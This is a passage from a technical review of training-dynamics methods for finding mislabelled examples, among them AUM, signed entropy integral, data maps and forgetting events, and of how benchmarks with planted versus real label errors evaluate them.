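Talukdar and colleagues identified such groups by reading the data and did not measure the similarity, but their other results fit the explanation. In SST-2, a set of film-review phrases labelled positive or negative, AUM caught about 60–65% of planted errors but also removed many correct labels. On the original data, filtering at the recommended 99th-percentile threshold consistently gave lower accuracy than not filtering.

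For an ambiguous example, similar examples may support several labels. In the item about the men at the bar, 56 annotators chose "contradiction" and 44 chose "neutral". If a network learned those proportions from similar items, "neutral" would have a margin of ln(0.44/0.56) = −0.24. The margin would be negative only because "neutral" is the less popular of two valid labels.

Negative values are common among correct labels. After planting errors in 40% of CIFAR-100, Pleiss and colleagues found negative AUMs for up to 40% of the correctly labelled images, or as many as 10,800 of 27,000. They use a threshold rather than flagging everything below zero, and it separated the two groups well in this experiment, with precision and recall both at about 90% or higher when errors were frequent. AUM did less well when CIFAR-100 had few errors, which is closer to a carefully labelled dataset.

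### Errors that support each other

When the same labelling error is repeated, the opposition to a wrong label weakens. Pleiss and colleagues tested this with a simple form of asymmetric mislabelling, in which they moved labels from each class to one neighbouring class, so that birds, for example, were mislabelled only as dogs.

The threshold can miss errors that are concentrated in one wrong class. Suppose 40% of the birds in a ten-class dataset have the label "dog", and the network learns the proportions. The fake class takes one example in eleven, which leaves probabilities of 6/11 for "bird", 4/11 for "dog" and 1/11 for the fake class. A bird labelled "dog" then has a margin of ln(4/6) = −0.41, while a bird in the fake class has a margin of ln(1/6) = −1.79. Because the mislabelled bird's margin is well above that of the threshold sample, the detector does not flag it. If the errors were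 spread evenly over the nine other classes, each wrong label would have a margin of about −2.6, low enough to flag.

The actual cutoff is above the typical threshold sample's score, so the method can tolerate some of this. AUM kept high precision and recall when 20% of the labels were moved, but recall fell at 30% and 40%. With 40% moved on CIFAR-10, test error was 41.3% after removing the flagged images, 43.7% with no cleaning, and 10.8% after training on correct labels only.

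Pleiss and colleagues expect such extreme noise to be uncommon in practice. A reviewer replied that errors in real datasets such as Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs from the web, are often unevenly distributed. Both can be true, since errors may be more common in certain classes without reaching 40%.

Margins can rank correctly labelled examples above mislabelled ones even when the threshold fails to separate them. In the calculation above, a correctly labelled bird has a margin of +0.41, so it still ranks above a bird labelled "dog". Li and colleagues' detector compares the pattern of parameter changes that each example would produce with the patterns typical of each class. When they moved 40% of the labels in each affected class to a similar class, the detector reached an AUC of 0.992 on CIFAR-10 and 0.935 on CIFAR-100.

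Even this detector misses many wrong labels that name a similar class, such as "dog" for a cat. In CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 labelled by human annotators, 35% of the labels that Li and colleagues count as wrong name a class closely related to the original one. Their method found 28% of these, compared with 54% of the wrong labels that name a class from an unrelated group. In a test on 1,000 species of plants and animals, it found 97% of the labels they had changed to a random species but only 49% of those changed to a related one.

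### Removing flagged examples and training again

Pleiss and colleagues also tested AUM by removing the images it flagged, training a new network on the rest and comparing it with an "oracle", a network trained on all the images whose labels they had not changed. Test errors on CIFAR-100, in percent, were as follows.

| Planted errors | No cleaning | Cleaned with AUM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50.4 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
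| 40% | 62.5 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| 60% | 76.2 | 47.0 | 44.8 |
| 80% | 91.8 | 68.3 | 55.1 |

A perfect detector of planted errors would remove only those errors, and the new network would match the oracle. At 20% and 40%, AUM did slightly better than the oracle. Removing planted errors alone cannot explain the gain, so AUM must also have removed other images whose absence helped.

Pleiss and colleagues suggest that the removed images had wrong or ambiguous labels in the original CIFAR-100. That is plausible, but test error can't confirm it, because a network of limited size might also do better without some correctly labelled images that it can't use well. The results show only that the removed images were unhelpful to this network.

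Removing the images AUM selected had mixed effects on datasets with no planted errors. On the original CIFAR-100, AUM removed 13% of the images and test error fell from 33.0% to 31.8%. On 50 classes of WebVision, whose labels come from web searches, it removed 17.8% and error fell from 21.4% to 19.8%. On ImageNet, it removed 2.7% and error rose slightly, from 24.2% to 24.4%. Removing random images from CIFAR-100 always increased the error, so the improvement there depended on which images AUM selected.

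One reviewer asked why AUM should flag hard examples as mislabelled less often than other methods do. The paper's best evidence is a comparison with two loss-based methods. Both made the network less accurate on the original CIFAR-100, and one discarded 27% of the images. Pleiss and colleagues infer that these methods had removed useful hard examples. AUM probably removed fewer, but its better overall accuracy does not show that it removed none.

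Feldman and Zhang saw the opposite effect on ImageNet when they removed the 32% of images with the highest memorisation values. Accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed the same number at random. Their selection was much larger than AUM's and used a different measure, so the results don't conflict. But their result shows that a group containing many wrong labels can be more useful for training than an average group, because of the rare correct examples in it.

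The distribution of AUM values is another reason for caution. When errors are planted, the values tend to form two distinct peaks, and the threshold falls between them. Pleiss and colleagues found no such division in the five real datasets they plotted, including WebVision and the original CIFAR-100. In those datasets, the threshold cuts through a continuous range, so examples just above and just below it have almost the same score.

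### Agreement between networks

Pleiss and colleagues computed AUM with six convolutional networks of different depths and designs on CIFAR-10 with 40% planted errors. The rankings were nearly identical across networks, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, while margins from a single epoch correlated at only about 0.75 to 0.8. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that AUM reflects properties of the dataset rather than of a particular model.

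This rules out the possibility that a low score is an accident of a single network or training run. But rarity is also a property of the dataset. If the training set has only one overhead truck, all six networks lack similar examples to learn from, so all six will give it a low score. They would also give similar scores to the tomatoes labelled "fruit" in the shop's dataset, whichever project's guidelines applied.

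Feldman and Zhang found strong correlations between the sets of CIFAR-100 examples that different architectures memorised, and such sets include both correctly and wrongly labelled examples. Agreement between networks would be better evidence of a wrong label if they had learned from separate data, since a second dataset might contain the kinds of truck that the first lacks.

### Opposition or missing support

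A rare but correctly labelled example can have the same margin as a mislabelled one, even though the first has few similar examples to support its label and the second has similar examples that contradict it. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) draws a related distinction between atypical examples, which a model is uncertain about because it has seen too little evidence, and corrupted examples, which are hard to learn for reasons that more data won't remove. Ordinary uncertainty is high for both, so the paper proposes training on altered copies of the examples to exaggerate the difference in how fast the model learns the two kinds.

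Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, look for opposition more directly. They split the training set in half, train a network until it fits every label in the first half, then continue training it on only the second half. For each example in the first half, they record when the network permanently stops predicting its assigned label.

The second half contains many birds labelled "bird", so the network soon forgets that one bird in the first half was labelled "dog". If the second half contains no trucks seen from overhead, nothing in it contradicts the label of the one in the first half, so the network forgets that label more slowly. On CIFAR-10 with 10% planted errors, forgetting time reached an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for several measures from the first round of training.

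Other training examples can also push a network away from a correct label. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the examples it forgot earliest included horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds. The network had learned to use the background, so ordinary aeroplane pictures pushed it towards classifying a horse against the sky as an aeroplane, and the horse's label looked wrong by the new measure as well.

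Another approach changes the training so that wrong labels have less influence. In *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025), the AUMs of correct and corrupted labels overlapped moderately under the standard cross-entropy loss. Of the losses tested, one that ignores low-confidence examples separated the two groups most clearly, because the network hardly learned from the wrong labels. But a rare correct example also starts with low confidence, so this loss could prevent the network from ever learning it.

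### The signed entropy integral

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* tries to separate hard examples from wrong labels by recording both how uncertain the model is and whether it agrees with the label. The entropy of its predictions is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K),

where p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of the K classes. H is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally probable.

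Entropy alone isn't enough because the formula does not use the assigned label. The paper compares two photographs of a nevus, or mole. One has the correct label and is hard for the model, and the other has the label "melanoma", a skin cancer. Their entropy curves are almost indistinguishable. The proposed score therefore adds a sign:

signed entropy = +H if the model predicts the assigned label, and −H if it predicts another class.

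The signed entropy integral (SEI) is the sum of these values over all epochs. A hard correct example typically starts with negative values and later gains positive ones, while a mislabelled example's values tend to stay negative. The method also uses a fake class to set the threshold, but takes the mean score of that class instead of the 99th percentile.

SEI can separate the two examples that tied on AUM. In a task with two classes, each margin determines the probabilities, so the scores follow from the earlier table. Counting a margin of 0 as disagreement, they are:

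| Example | AUM | SEI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct label | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Rare, correct label | −1.0 | −1.25 |
| Plainly wrong label | −2.8 | −1.32 |
| Wrong but confusable label | −1.0 | −2.81 |

Both wrong labels now rank below the rare correct one, but the plainly wrong label only just does. When the model confidently predicts another class, entropy is close to 0, so the strongest disagreement barely changes the score. This may matter less in practice, since entropy stayed high throughout training for the mislabelled medical images in the paper. SEI also depends on the model learning to predict the correct label before training ends. It gives no positive values to a rare example that the model never learns, and many to a wrong label that the model memorises early.

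The sign helps. In one test, the researchers changed 10% of the labels in a set of prostate tissue images, choosing wrong labels that a reference classifier tended to confuse with the right ones. F1 was 73.2% with the sign and 51.8% without it. On skin images, the figures were 47.8% and 35.3%.

Two tests used naturally occurring label errors. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the assigned labels came from radiology reports, and the majority vote of five radiologists served as the truth. SEI reached an F1 of 83.6% on this set, compared with 80.3% for AUM. On CIFAR-100N, SEI reached 81.4% and AUM 74.5%. SimiFeat came second on CIFAR-100N, at 79.2%. It compares an image's label with those of its neighbours in the features of a pretrained model and does not use training dynamics.

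These are real improvements over AUM, but F1 depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, and the two methods set their thresholds differently. SEI still flags many correct labels. On the prostate images with half of the labels changed, it flagged 14% to 26% of the correct labels, depending on the class. The smallest class had the lowest rate, which the paper takes as a sign that SEI does not penalise minorities. But that class had about 4,100 images before the researchers set some aside for testing, so the result is little evidence of how SEI treats rare kinds of tissue within a class.

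The paper explicitly leaves out annotator disagreement and ambiguous annotations, and assumes each image has one correct label. For CheXpert, the researchers removed cases with uncertain or missing labels before the test. They also point out that even experienced dermatologists may disagree about a skin lesion if they haven't examined the tissue. Such cases are common in medicine, and the reported F1 does not show how SEI would handle them.

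For CIFAR-100N, the researchers treat the original CIFAR-100 labels as correct, although some are wrong. If an annotator corrected one of these, the test counts the correction as an error, and a detector scores higher for flagging it. The test also counts a second valid label for a blurred image as an error. Labels from closely related classes make up 35% of the supposed errors, and some of them may also be valid.

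## Confidence and variability scores and what they measure

AUM reduces an example's training record to one number, while a data map uses two. Confidence is the average probability the model gives the assigned label across epochs, and variability is how much that probability varies from epoch to epoch. Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced data maps in *Dataset Cartography* (2020) to give an overview of datasets too large to read, and tested whether the maps also reveal wrong labels.

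Variability can separate examples that AUM can't. If the truck and the cat with an AUM of −1.0 came from a task with two classes, the probability of the truck's given label would rise from 0.05 to 0.73, and that of the cat's from 0.12 to 0.50. The averages are close, at 0.33 and 0.29, but the truck's probability varies twice as much. This difference helps to find the wrong label only if the probabilities of wrong labels generally vary less than those of correct ones, which is not always the case.

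### The two formulas

For an example with an assigned label, let p₁ to p_E be the probabilities that the model gives that label after each of E epochs. Then

confidence: μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

variability: σ = √( [(p₁ − μ)² + (p₂ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E ).

Swayamdipta and colleagues describe μ as the model's confidence in the "true class", but the calculation uses the assigned label. A data map plots each example as a point, with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. It has three regions:

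- Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability.
- Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability.
- Ambiguous examples have high variability.

"Ambiguous" here means ambiguous to the model. An image of a truck seen from overhead can fall in this region even though any annotator would label it easily.

The regions have no fixed boundaries. For their retraining experiments, Swayamdipta and colleagues took the most extreme third of the examples on each measure. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) used data maps to choose handwritten digits for people to relabel. It classed digits as hard if their confidence was below 0.3 and their variability was below 0.125 in one collection or 0.1 in the other. The researchers adjusted these limits to get enough digits of each kind. They also had to train for more epochs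 on the more difficult collection before the regions became stable.

### Why the two axes are not independent

A probability p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is never larger than p. The mean of the squared probabilities therefore can't exceed μ. Since the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean,

σ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ).

For a given confidence, variability reaches its upper limit only if every probability is exactly 0 or 1. At a confidence of 0.5, variability can be as high as 0.5, but at 0.05 it can't exceed 0.22. An example with very low confidence must therefore have fairly low variability too, so the hard-to-learn region's low-variability condition adds little to its low-confidence condition.

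Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, give a formula that shows what makes up the difference. They split the total uncertainty about whether a prediction will match the assigned label into two parts. In the notation used here, the result is

μ(1 − μ) = σ² + the mean of p(1 − p).

The last term is large when the model keeps giving the label a probability near 0.5. Seedat and colleagues call it aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more examples of the same kind would not remove. Four invented examples show how the measures behave.

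| Example | Probability of the assigned label | Confidence | Variability | Highest possible variability | Mean of p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct label | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Wrong label, never fitted | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Label learned late | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
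| Two valid labels | 0.44 in every epoch | 0.44 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last example could be the item about the men at the bar with the assigned label "neutral", if the model immediately learned what proportion of annotators chose each label. People split almost evenly over it, yet its variability is 0, so it falls outside the region called ambiguous. Seedat and colleagues make this objection to data maps, using an example whose probability stays at 0.5 throughout training. They propose replacing variability as the second axis with the mean of p(1 − p), which is highest for such examples.

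The new measure improves the definition of "ambiguous", but still defines it in terms of the model. In a task with two classes, a model that has learned nothing about an example will also keep giving the example's label a probability of about 0.5. The measure also adds no information to confidence and variability, because it is a function of the two, so two examples at the same point on a data map have the same value.

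### One record with two explanations

The label learned late in the table could be the correct label for the overhead truck, or it could be a wrong label that the network memorised, such as "dog" on a picture of a cat. Confidence is 0.32 and variability is 0.27 in both cases. A third measure, such as the epoch at which the prediction changed, wouldn't help tell the two cases apart, because it would be computed from the same five probabilities.

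Real networks learn rare and mislabelled examples over similar periods of training. Maini and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, each containing five kinds of object, with 500 images of the most common kind and 32 of the rarest. The network tended to learn images of rarer kinds later. In a separate test, they changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random. The network learned many of the mislabelled images at the same time as many correctly labelled ones.

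Medical records contain another kind of correct label that gets low confidence. Seedat and colleagues describe patients who survive despite a poor prognosis. If most patients with similar records died, a model will give survival a low probability throughout training. The label is still correct, but the model may be unable to predict it from the recorded features.

The length of training also affects where an example appears. If the network in the late-learning example trained for five more epochs and gave the label a probability of 0.95 each time, confidence would rise from 0.32 to 0.64 and variability from 0.27 to 0.37. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would flag the example after five epochs but not after ten.

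### Confidence and human agreement

Some examples in SNLI, the inference dataset, have labels from several annotators. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared how much the annotators agreed on these examples with where the examples fell on the map. Agreement rose with confidence, but among examples with about the same confidence, variability gave little further information about agreement. Variability, which defines the "ambiguous" region, is therefore less useful than confidence for finding examples that people disagree about.

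This result also makes low confidence harder to interpret, because annotators may disagree when one of them makes a mistake or when several labels are valid. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* that models often have low confidence in disputed examples whose labels are not wrong. They trained classifiers on the majority labels of three collections of social media posts, which annotators had judged for offensiveness or hate speech. The correlations between confidence and the share of annotators who chose the majority label were 0.37, 0.44 and 0.45.

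Correlations of that size mean agreement accounts for about 14% to 20% of the variation in confidence. The true relationship may be stronger, because each post had only about two to five annotators, too few to measure agreement well. But the correlation alone cannot show how many low-confidence labels were errors.

Anand and colleagues also trained a model to predict each annotator's label separately. For posts where the ordinary model's confidence in the majority label was below 0.5, the new model had higher confidence in the minority's labels than in the majority's. They take this as a sign that a model can learn something from the minority labels. But part of the effect may come from how they selected the posts, because in the two datasets with only two labels, an ordinary model with confidence below 0.5 in the majority label must have confidence above 0.5 in the minority label.

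ChaosNLI has 100 labels per item, which allows a more precise test. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, trained two groups of language models on SNLI and MNLI. They saved copies of the models during training and calculated the mean probability that the copies gave to the majority label of each ChaosNLI item. They then ranked the items from highest to lowest confidence and from least to most human disagreement, measured by entropy, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. On the SNLI items it was 0.44 for the group of smaller models and 0.37 for the group of larger ones, and on the MNLI items it was only 0.11 and 0.18.

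ChaosNLI leaves out the clear cases that would probably raise the correlation. The models also never trained on these items, so the test shows how confidence behaves on new examples rather than on training examples. Even so, the results are a reason not to use low confidence as a substitute for asking more people, especially since they differed so much between the two datasets.

Measures that ignored the majority label usually did even worse. Mickus and colleagues found that the models often agreed on one label when people did not. They also tried training on the full distribution of human labels, using sentences labelled for sentiment. This raised the correlation for mean probability only from 0.14 to 0.15 in one group and from 0.19 to 0.23 in the other.

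Trained image classifiers show a similar pattern. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight models with human labels for CIFAR-10H and for FER+, a set of photographs of facial expressions. Correlations between model uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight models predicted the same class although the annotators were not unanimous. That percentage probably overstates the problem, because one careless answer among about 50 makes an image count as disputed. The correlations are better evidence, since they account for the amount of disagreement.

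### A perfect score on planted errors

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested detection on WinoGrande, a set of sentences that each have a gap and two options for filling it, one of them correct. They flipped the labels of 1% of the training examples, all from the easy-to-learn region, and retrained the model. A classifier that used only confidence then identified the flipped labels with an F1 of 100%, compared with 70% for one that used only variability.

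Flipping the labels of easy examples made the task about as favourable to confidence as possible. If the model gives the original label a probability of 0.95, it gives the flipped one 0.05, so the errors start with much lower confidence than the correct labels around them. The experiment planted no errors among rare or confusing examples, where a wrong label and a correct one could have the same confidence. It also flipped only 1% of the labels, too few to form a pattern the model could learn.

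Variability did worse because, with two options, the same model outputs give the same variability whichever label is used. The probability of one label is always 1 minus the probability of the other, and the standard deviation of 1 − p is the same as that of p. Variability can therefore reveal a flipped label only because training on that label changes the model's outputs.

Confidence was less accurate at finding label errors that Maini and colleagues introduced at random. When they changed 10% of the labels, mean confidence had an AUC of 0.95 on CIFAR-10, 0.86 on CIFAR-100 and 0.79 on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

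### What two people found among the flagged examples

Swayamdipta and colleagues then used confidence to flag examples in the original WinoGrande and SNLI data, and two of them relabelled a sample by hand. In WinoGrande, they judged 67% of the flagged examples to be "mislabeled or ambiguous", compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

The differences are large, so confidence does find problems in real data. But the results group wrong labels with ambiguous examples, which a person cleaning a dataset needs to treat differently. They can correct a wrong label, but an ambiguous example may need several labels, a clearer guideline or no change. Flagging the item about the men at the bar would count as a success here, even though both "contradiction" and "neutral" are valid.

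The 76% for SNLI is therefore an upper limit on the precision for label errors in the sample. The actual precision could be 50% or 26%, for example, and either would be consistent with the published percentages. Measuring precision for label errors requires data in which people have marked each label as valid or not, such as VariErr.

### Estimating the errors that the detector missed

The labels from the unflagged sample make it possible to estimate recall, which few tests on real data allow. The detector flagged about 15,000 of the roughly 549,000 training examples in SNLI, leaving about 534,000. Treating "mislabeled or ambiguous" as a single category for the moment, the calculation is:

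- found: 15,000 × 0.76 = 11,400
- missed: 534,000 × 0.04 ≈ 21,400
- recall: 11,400 / (11,400 + 21,400) ≈ 35%

The detector probably missed more of these examples than it found. They were 19 times as common among the flagged examples as among the unflagged ones, but the unflagged group is so large that even a low rate means many examples.

The estimate is very rough. If the 4% came from two examples out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 14%. Across that interval, the number of examples the detector missed rises from about 5,300 to 75,000, and recall falls from 68% to 13%. A larger sample of flagged examples would hardly narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged ones.

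Recall for label errors alone could differ from recall for the whole category, which also includes ambiguous examples. If 50% of the flagged examples and 1% of the unflagged ones are mislabelled, the detector found 7,500 errors and missed about 5,300, for a recall of 58%. If the rates are 26% and 3%, it found 3,900 and missed about 16,000, for a recall of 20%.

On WinoGrande, the same calculation gives a lower recall. The detector flagged 31 of about 40,000 training examples, and about 21 of those were mislabelled or ambiguous. At a rate of 13% among the unflagged examples, it missed about 5,200 more, so its recall was 0.4%. Even if the true rate were 5%, it would have missed about 2,000, and recall would be only 1%. The same detector had reached an F1 of 100% on planted errors in this dataset.

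The size of the WinoGrande sample is unclear. Swayamdipta and colleagues report 31 flagged examples but a sample of 50, so the sample can't have come entirely from the flagged group. It may have included both flagged and unflagged examples. If the SNLI sample was also split, with 25 of each, the 4% is one example and the interval extends to about 20%.

Confidence scores probably miss some errors because the same labelling mistake is repeated across the dataset. Larson and Leach found that a model trained on RVL-CDIP, a dataset of scanned documents labelled without written criteria, gives high confidence to wrong labels. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that a label is right when the guidelines were unclear.

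### What removing low-confidence examples would cost

Swayamdipta and colleagues also trained models on selected parts of WinoGrande and tested them on a different dataset. A model trained on only the hardest-to-learn third was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on all the data. The gain is small, but accuracy would have fallen sharply if most of the labels in that third had been wrong, because a model choosing between two options would have learned to prefer the wrong one.

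The result shows that deleting every example with fairly low confidence would throw away a lot of useful data. It does not mean that the third contained few errors, because models can tolerate a fair number of wrong labels and the 31 flagged examples are a tiny part of the third.

A small project using a smaller language model got a very different result on SNLI. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (Bishnu and Gondoputro, 2022) compared several ways of choosing a third of the data.

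| Training data | Accuracy on the SNLI test set |
|---|---|
| All examples | 89.8% |
| Third with the highest variability | 88.9% |
| Random third | 87.9% |
| Easiest-to-learn third | 82.9% |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 58.6% |

Bishnu and Gondoputro found wrong labels in the hardest third and suspect that these partly caused its poor result. One example pairs a sentence about two dogs playing in the snow with a sentence about two dogs being outside, but is labelled "contradiction".

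Errors probably can't explain the whole drop. SNLI has an estimated 33,000 mislabelled or ambiguous examples, and its hardest third contains about 183,000 examples. Even if all 33,000 were in that third, they would make up only 18% of it. Using the upper end of the interval for the unflagged rate, the share would be 47%. The selection itself may have caused much of the drop. Choosing the examples that a model gets wrong selects for exceptions to the patterns it relies on, and a new model trained only on those exceptions may learn the patterns in reverse.

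Training only on hard examples is also a different test from removing them and training on the rest. Maini and colleagues ran the second test on CIFAR-10, removing the images that a network had learned last. With no planted errors, this lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of images at random. With 10% planted errors, it did little better than random removal, presumably because losing useful rare images offset the benefit of removing wrong labels. Learning time and confidence are different measures, but a label learned late usually has low confidence.

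### Forgetting events

A related score counts how often a network forgets an example it had already learned. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, define a forgetting event as a change from predicting the assigned label to predicting another class. They check the network's prediction for an example each time that example comes up in training. Second-split forgetting, described earlier, happens instead when a network is trained on new data.

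About 31% of the images in CIFAR-10 had no forgetting events in any of five training runs, and most of these were easy to recognise. The most forgotten images tended to have uncommon features, such as a truck against a brown background. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the labels at random, the most forgotten images were mislabelled ones. A high forgetting count, like low confidence, can therefore occur for both mislabelled examples and unusual but correctly labelled ones.

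Forgetting counts can also miss wrong labels that low confidence would catch. The late-learned label in the table goes from 0.05 to 0.75 without ever falling, so a wrong label that a network memorises this way has no forgetting events. Maini and colleagues suggest this is why forgetting counts did badly in their tests, with an AUC of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100 (random guessing would give 0.50). *LiLAW* (2025) reports similar results on CIFAR-100 with half the labels changed. After ten epochs, forgetting counts had an AUC of 0.58, a score based on data maps had 0.70, and AUM had 0.96.

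Toneva and colleagues found the counts more useful for choosing which examples to leave out. A network trained without the 30% of CIFAR-10 images that had the fewest forgetting events was about as accurate as one trained on the full set. Removing a group of 5,000 images generally reduced accuracy more when the images had higher counts. The trend reversed only for the most forgotten images, some of which seemed to make the network worse.

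## Tests with planted errors, real errors and retraining

The choice of test can affect the results more than the choice of detector. On WinoGrande, confidence found every planted error but probably missed nearly all the wrong and ambiguous labels already in the data.

Researchers test detectors in three main ways. They can plant errors in a dataset whose labels are almost all correct, which gives exact precision and recall, but only for the kind of error they planted. They can have people judge the labels in a real dataset. This measures performance on the errors that annotators make, but it is slow, and people often check only labels that a detector has already flagged. Finally, they can remove the flagged examples, train a new model and see whether it is more accurate. Retraining needs no human checking, but it measures whether the removed examples helped the model, not whether their labels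 were wrong.

### Three patterns of planted errors

Seedat and colleagues define their three patterns of mislabelling by the probability that an example of true class i gets the wrong label j when an error occurs. With k classes, these are:

- uniform: P(Y\* = j | Y = i) = 1/(k − 1)
- asymmetric: P(Y\* = j | Y = i) = p_ij
- instance-dependent: P(Y\* = j | Y = i, X = x) = p_ij(x)

Here Y is the true label, Y\* is the wrong label that replaces it, and X is the input. The value of p_ij can vary with the pair of classes, and p_ij(x) can also vary with the example.

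Suppose a dataset with ten classes contains 1,000 cars, 100 of them boxy, and 50 of the cars have wrong labels. The 100 boxy cars would have roughly these labels under each pattern:

| Pattern of errors | Labelled "car" | Labelled "truck" | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Asymmetric, always "truck" | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Instance-dependent, only boxy cars become "truck" | 50 | 50 | 0 |

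Every row has 50 errors in total. A model that learned these proportions would give the label "truck" on a boxy car a probability of 0.6%, 5% or 50%, depending on the row. Uniform errors are the easiest to find because they are spread across all the wrong labels, so few similar examples share any one of them. In the last row, the wrong label "truck" is as probable as the right label "car", so confidence can't separate them.

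### A benchmark of 13 methods

Most detectors have been tested only on errors that are easy to find. Of the 18 methods that Seedat and colleagues reviewed, only one came with a quantitative test on instance-dependent errors. They therefore tested 13 methods on eight kinds of hardness, including the three patterns of mislabelling, images with added noise, images from an unrelated dataset, and shifted or magnified images.

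They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because less than 0.5% of the labels in either are wrong. They altered between 5% and 50% of the examples, trained two networks and repeated each run with three random seeds. There were more than 14,000 combinations of method, hardness, proportion, dataset, network and seed. The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is closely related to average precision.

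| Method | What the score uses | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Data maps, Data-IQ, AUM | Probabilities or logits during training | Best overall |
| GraNd | Size of the update each example would cause | Good when few examples are hard, much weaker when many are |
| Prototypicality | Distance from the average example of the class | Very strong on instance-dependent errors |
| ALLSH | Change in the prediction when the image is altered | Suited to unusual images rather than wrong labels |

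Uniform errors and images from an unrelated dataset were much easier to detect than instance-dependent errors and atypical images. Differences between methods of the same type were not statistically significant. Data maps, Data-IQ and AUM ranked examples more consistently from run to run than most other methods. Tests on chest X-rays that several radiologists had checked gave similar results.

The instance-dependent test may have been easier than its name implies. The benchmark's tutorial code makes these errors with a fixed table that changes the label 1 to 7 and car to truck, whatever the image looks like. Such errors are asymmetric by the formulas above. Errors that depended on the image, such as ones concentrated on boxy cars, would probably be harder to find.

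The benchmark also counts atypical images as examples to detect. A score that ranks both wrong labels and atypical images as hard can do well on both tests, but someone using it to find wrong labels will get the atypical images as false alarms. Seedat and colleagues found that images magnified ten times scored as harder than images magnified twice, although their labels were equally correct. They acknowledge that a user cannot tell from the scores which kind of hardness a dataset contains.

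### Real errors in language data

Klie and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine English datasets. They changed 5% of the labels at random in three of the datasets. The other six contain errors that arose during annotation. The table gives the average precision of two scores, data-map confidence and "held-out probability". Held-out probability is the probability that a model gives to an example's assigned label after training only on other examples.

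| Dataset | Source of the known errors | Labels counted as wrong | Data-map confidence | Held-out probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, travel enquiries | Planted | 4.8% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| SST, film reviews | Planted | 4.9% | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GUM, parts of speech | Planted | 5.0% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| IMDb, film reviews | Crowdworkers' checks | 2.0% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| CoNLL-2003, names | Manual correction | 4.8% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
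| Flights, details in text | Experts' corrections | 4.1% | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Forex, details in text | Experts' corrections | 7.8% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Companies, details in text | Experts' corrections | 23.8% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Tweets, parts of speech | Disagreement between two annotators | 11.8% | 0.27 | 0.42 |

A random ranking scores about the share of wrong labels, which is the same in ATIS and CoNLL-2003. Confidence scored about 20 times better than chance on ATIS but only three times better on CoNLL-2003. Klie and colleagues conclude that performance drops sharply in practice. Some of the drop may come from differences between the datasets, because the study did not test any dataset with both planted and real errors. Even random errors can be hard to find when the task is difficult, as on SST.

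In the table, confidence did better than held-out probability on two of the three datasets with planted errors, but worse on all six of the others. A developer who chose between them using ATIS and SST would have picked confidence, which did worse on real errors. But confidence needs only one training run, whereas held-out probability needed ten.

The lists of real errors are also imperfect. Crowdworkers checked only the IMDb labels that one detector had flagged, and annotators corrected CoNLL-2003 labels that a different detector had flagged. If a new detector finds an error that the earlier one missed, the test counts it as a false alarm. In the tweets, a label counts as wrong whenever two annotators disagree, so some of the "errors" may be valid labels.

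### A detector trained on planted errors

Jia and colleagues asked whether a program could learn to recognise wrong labels from the whole record of training, instead of using a formula such as the mean to summarise it. They changed some of the labels in CIFAR-100, trained an image classifier on the altered dataset and recorded the probability it gave each assigned label at every epoch. They then trained a second, small network to read each sequence of probabilities and predict whether they had changed the label. They could apply this second network to other datasets without training it further.

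An analysis of three examples suggests that the early epochs mattered most to the detector, as they do in AUM. The detector also used later epochs, when the probabilities of wrong labels vary more than those of right ones. It ranked planted errors better than AUM did, including errors that stayed within groups of similar classes.

The detector could still make errors on other datasets because of the data it was trained on. Its only input is the sequence of probabilities for the assigned label, so it cannot distinguish a rare truck from a mislabelled cat if their sequences match. At best, it learns how often such a sequence belonged to a wrong label in the altered CIFAR-100. That proportion will be too high for a dataset with fewer errors or more rare examples.

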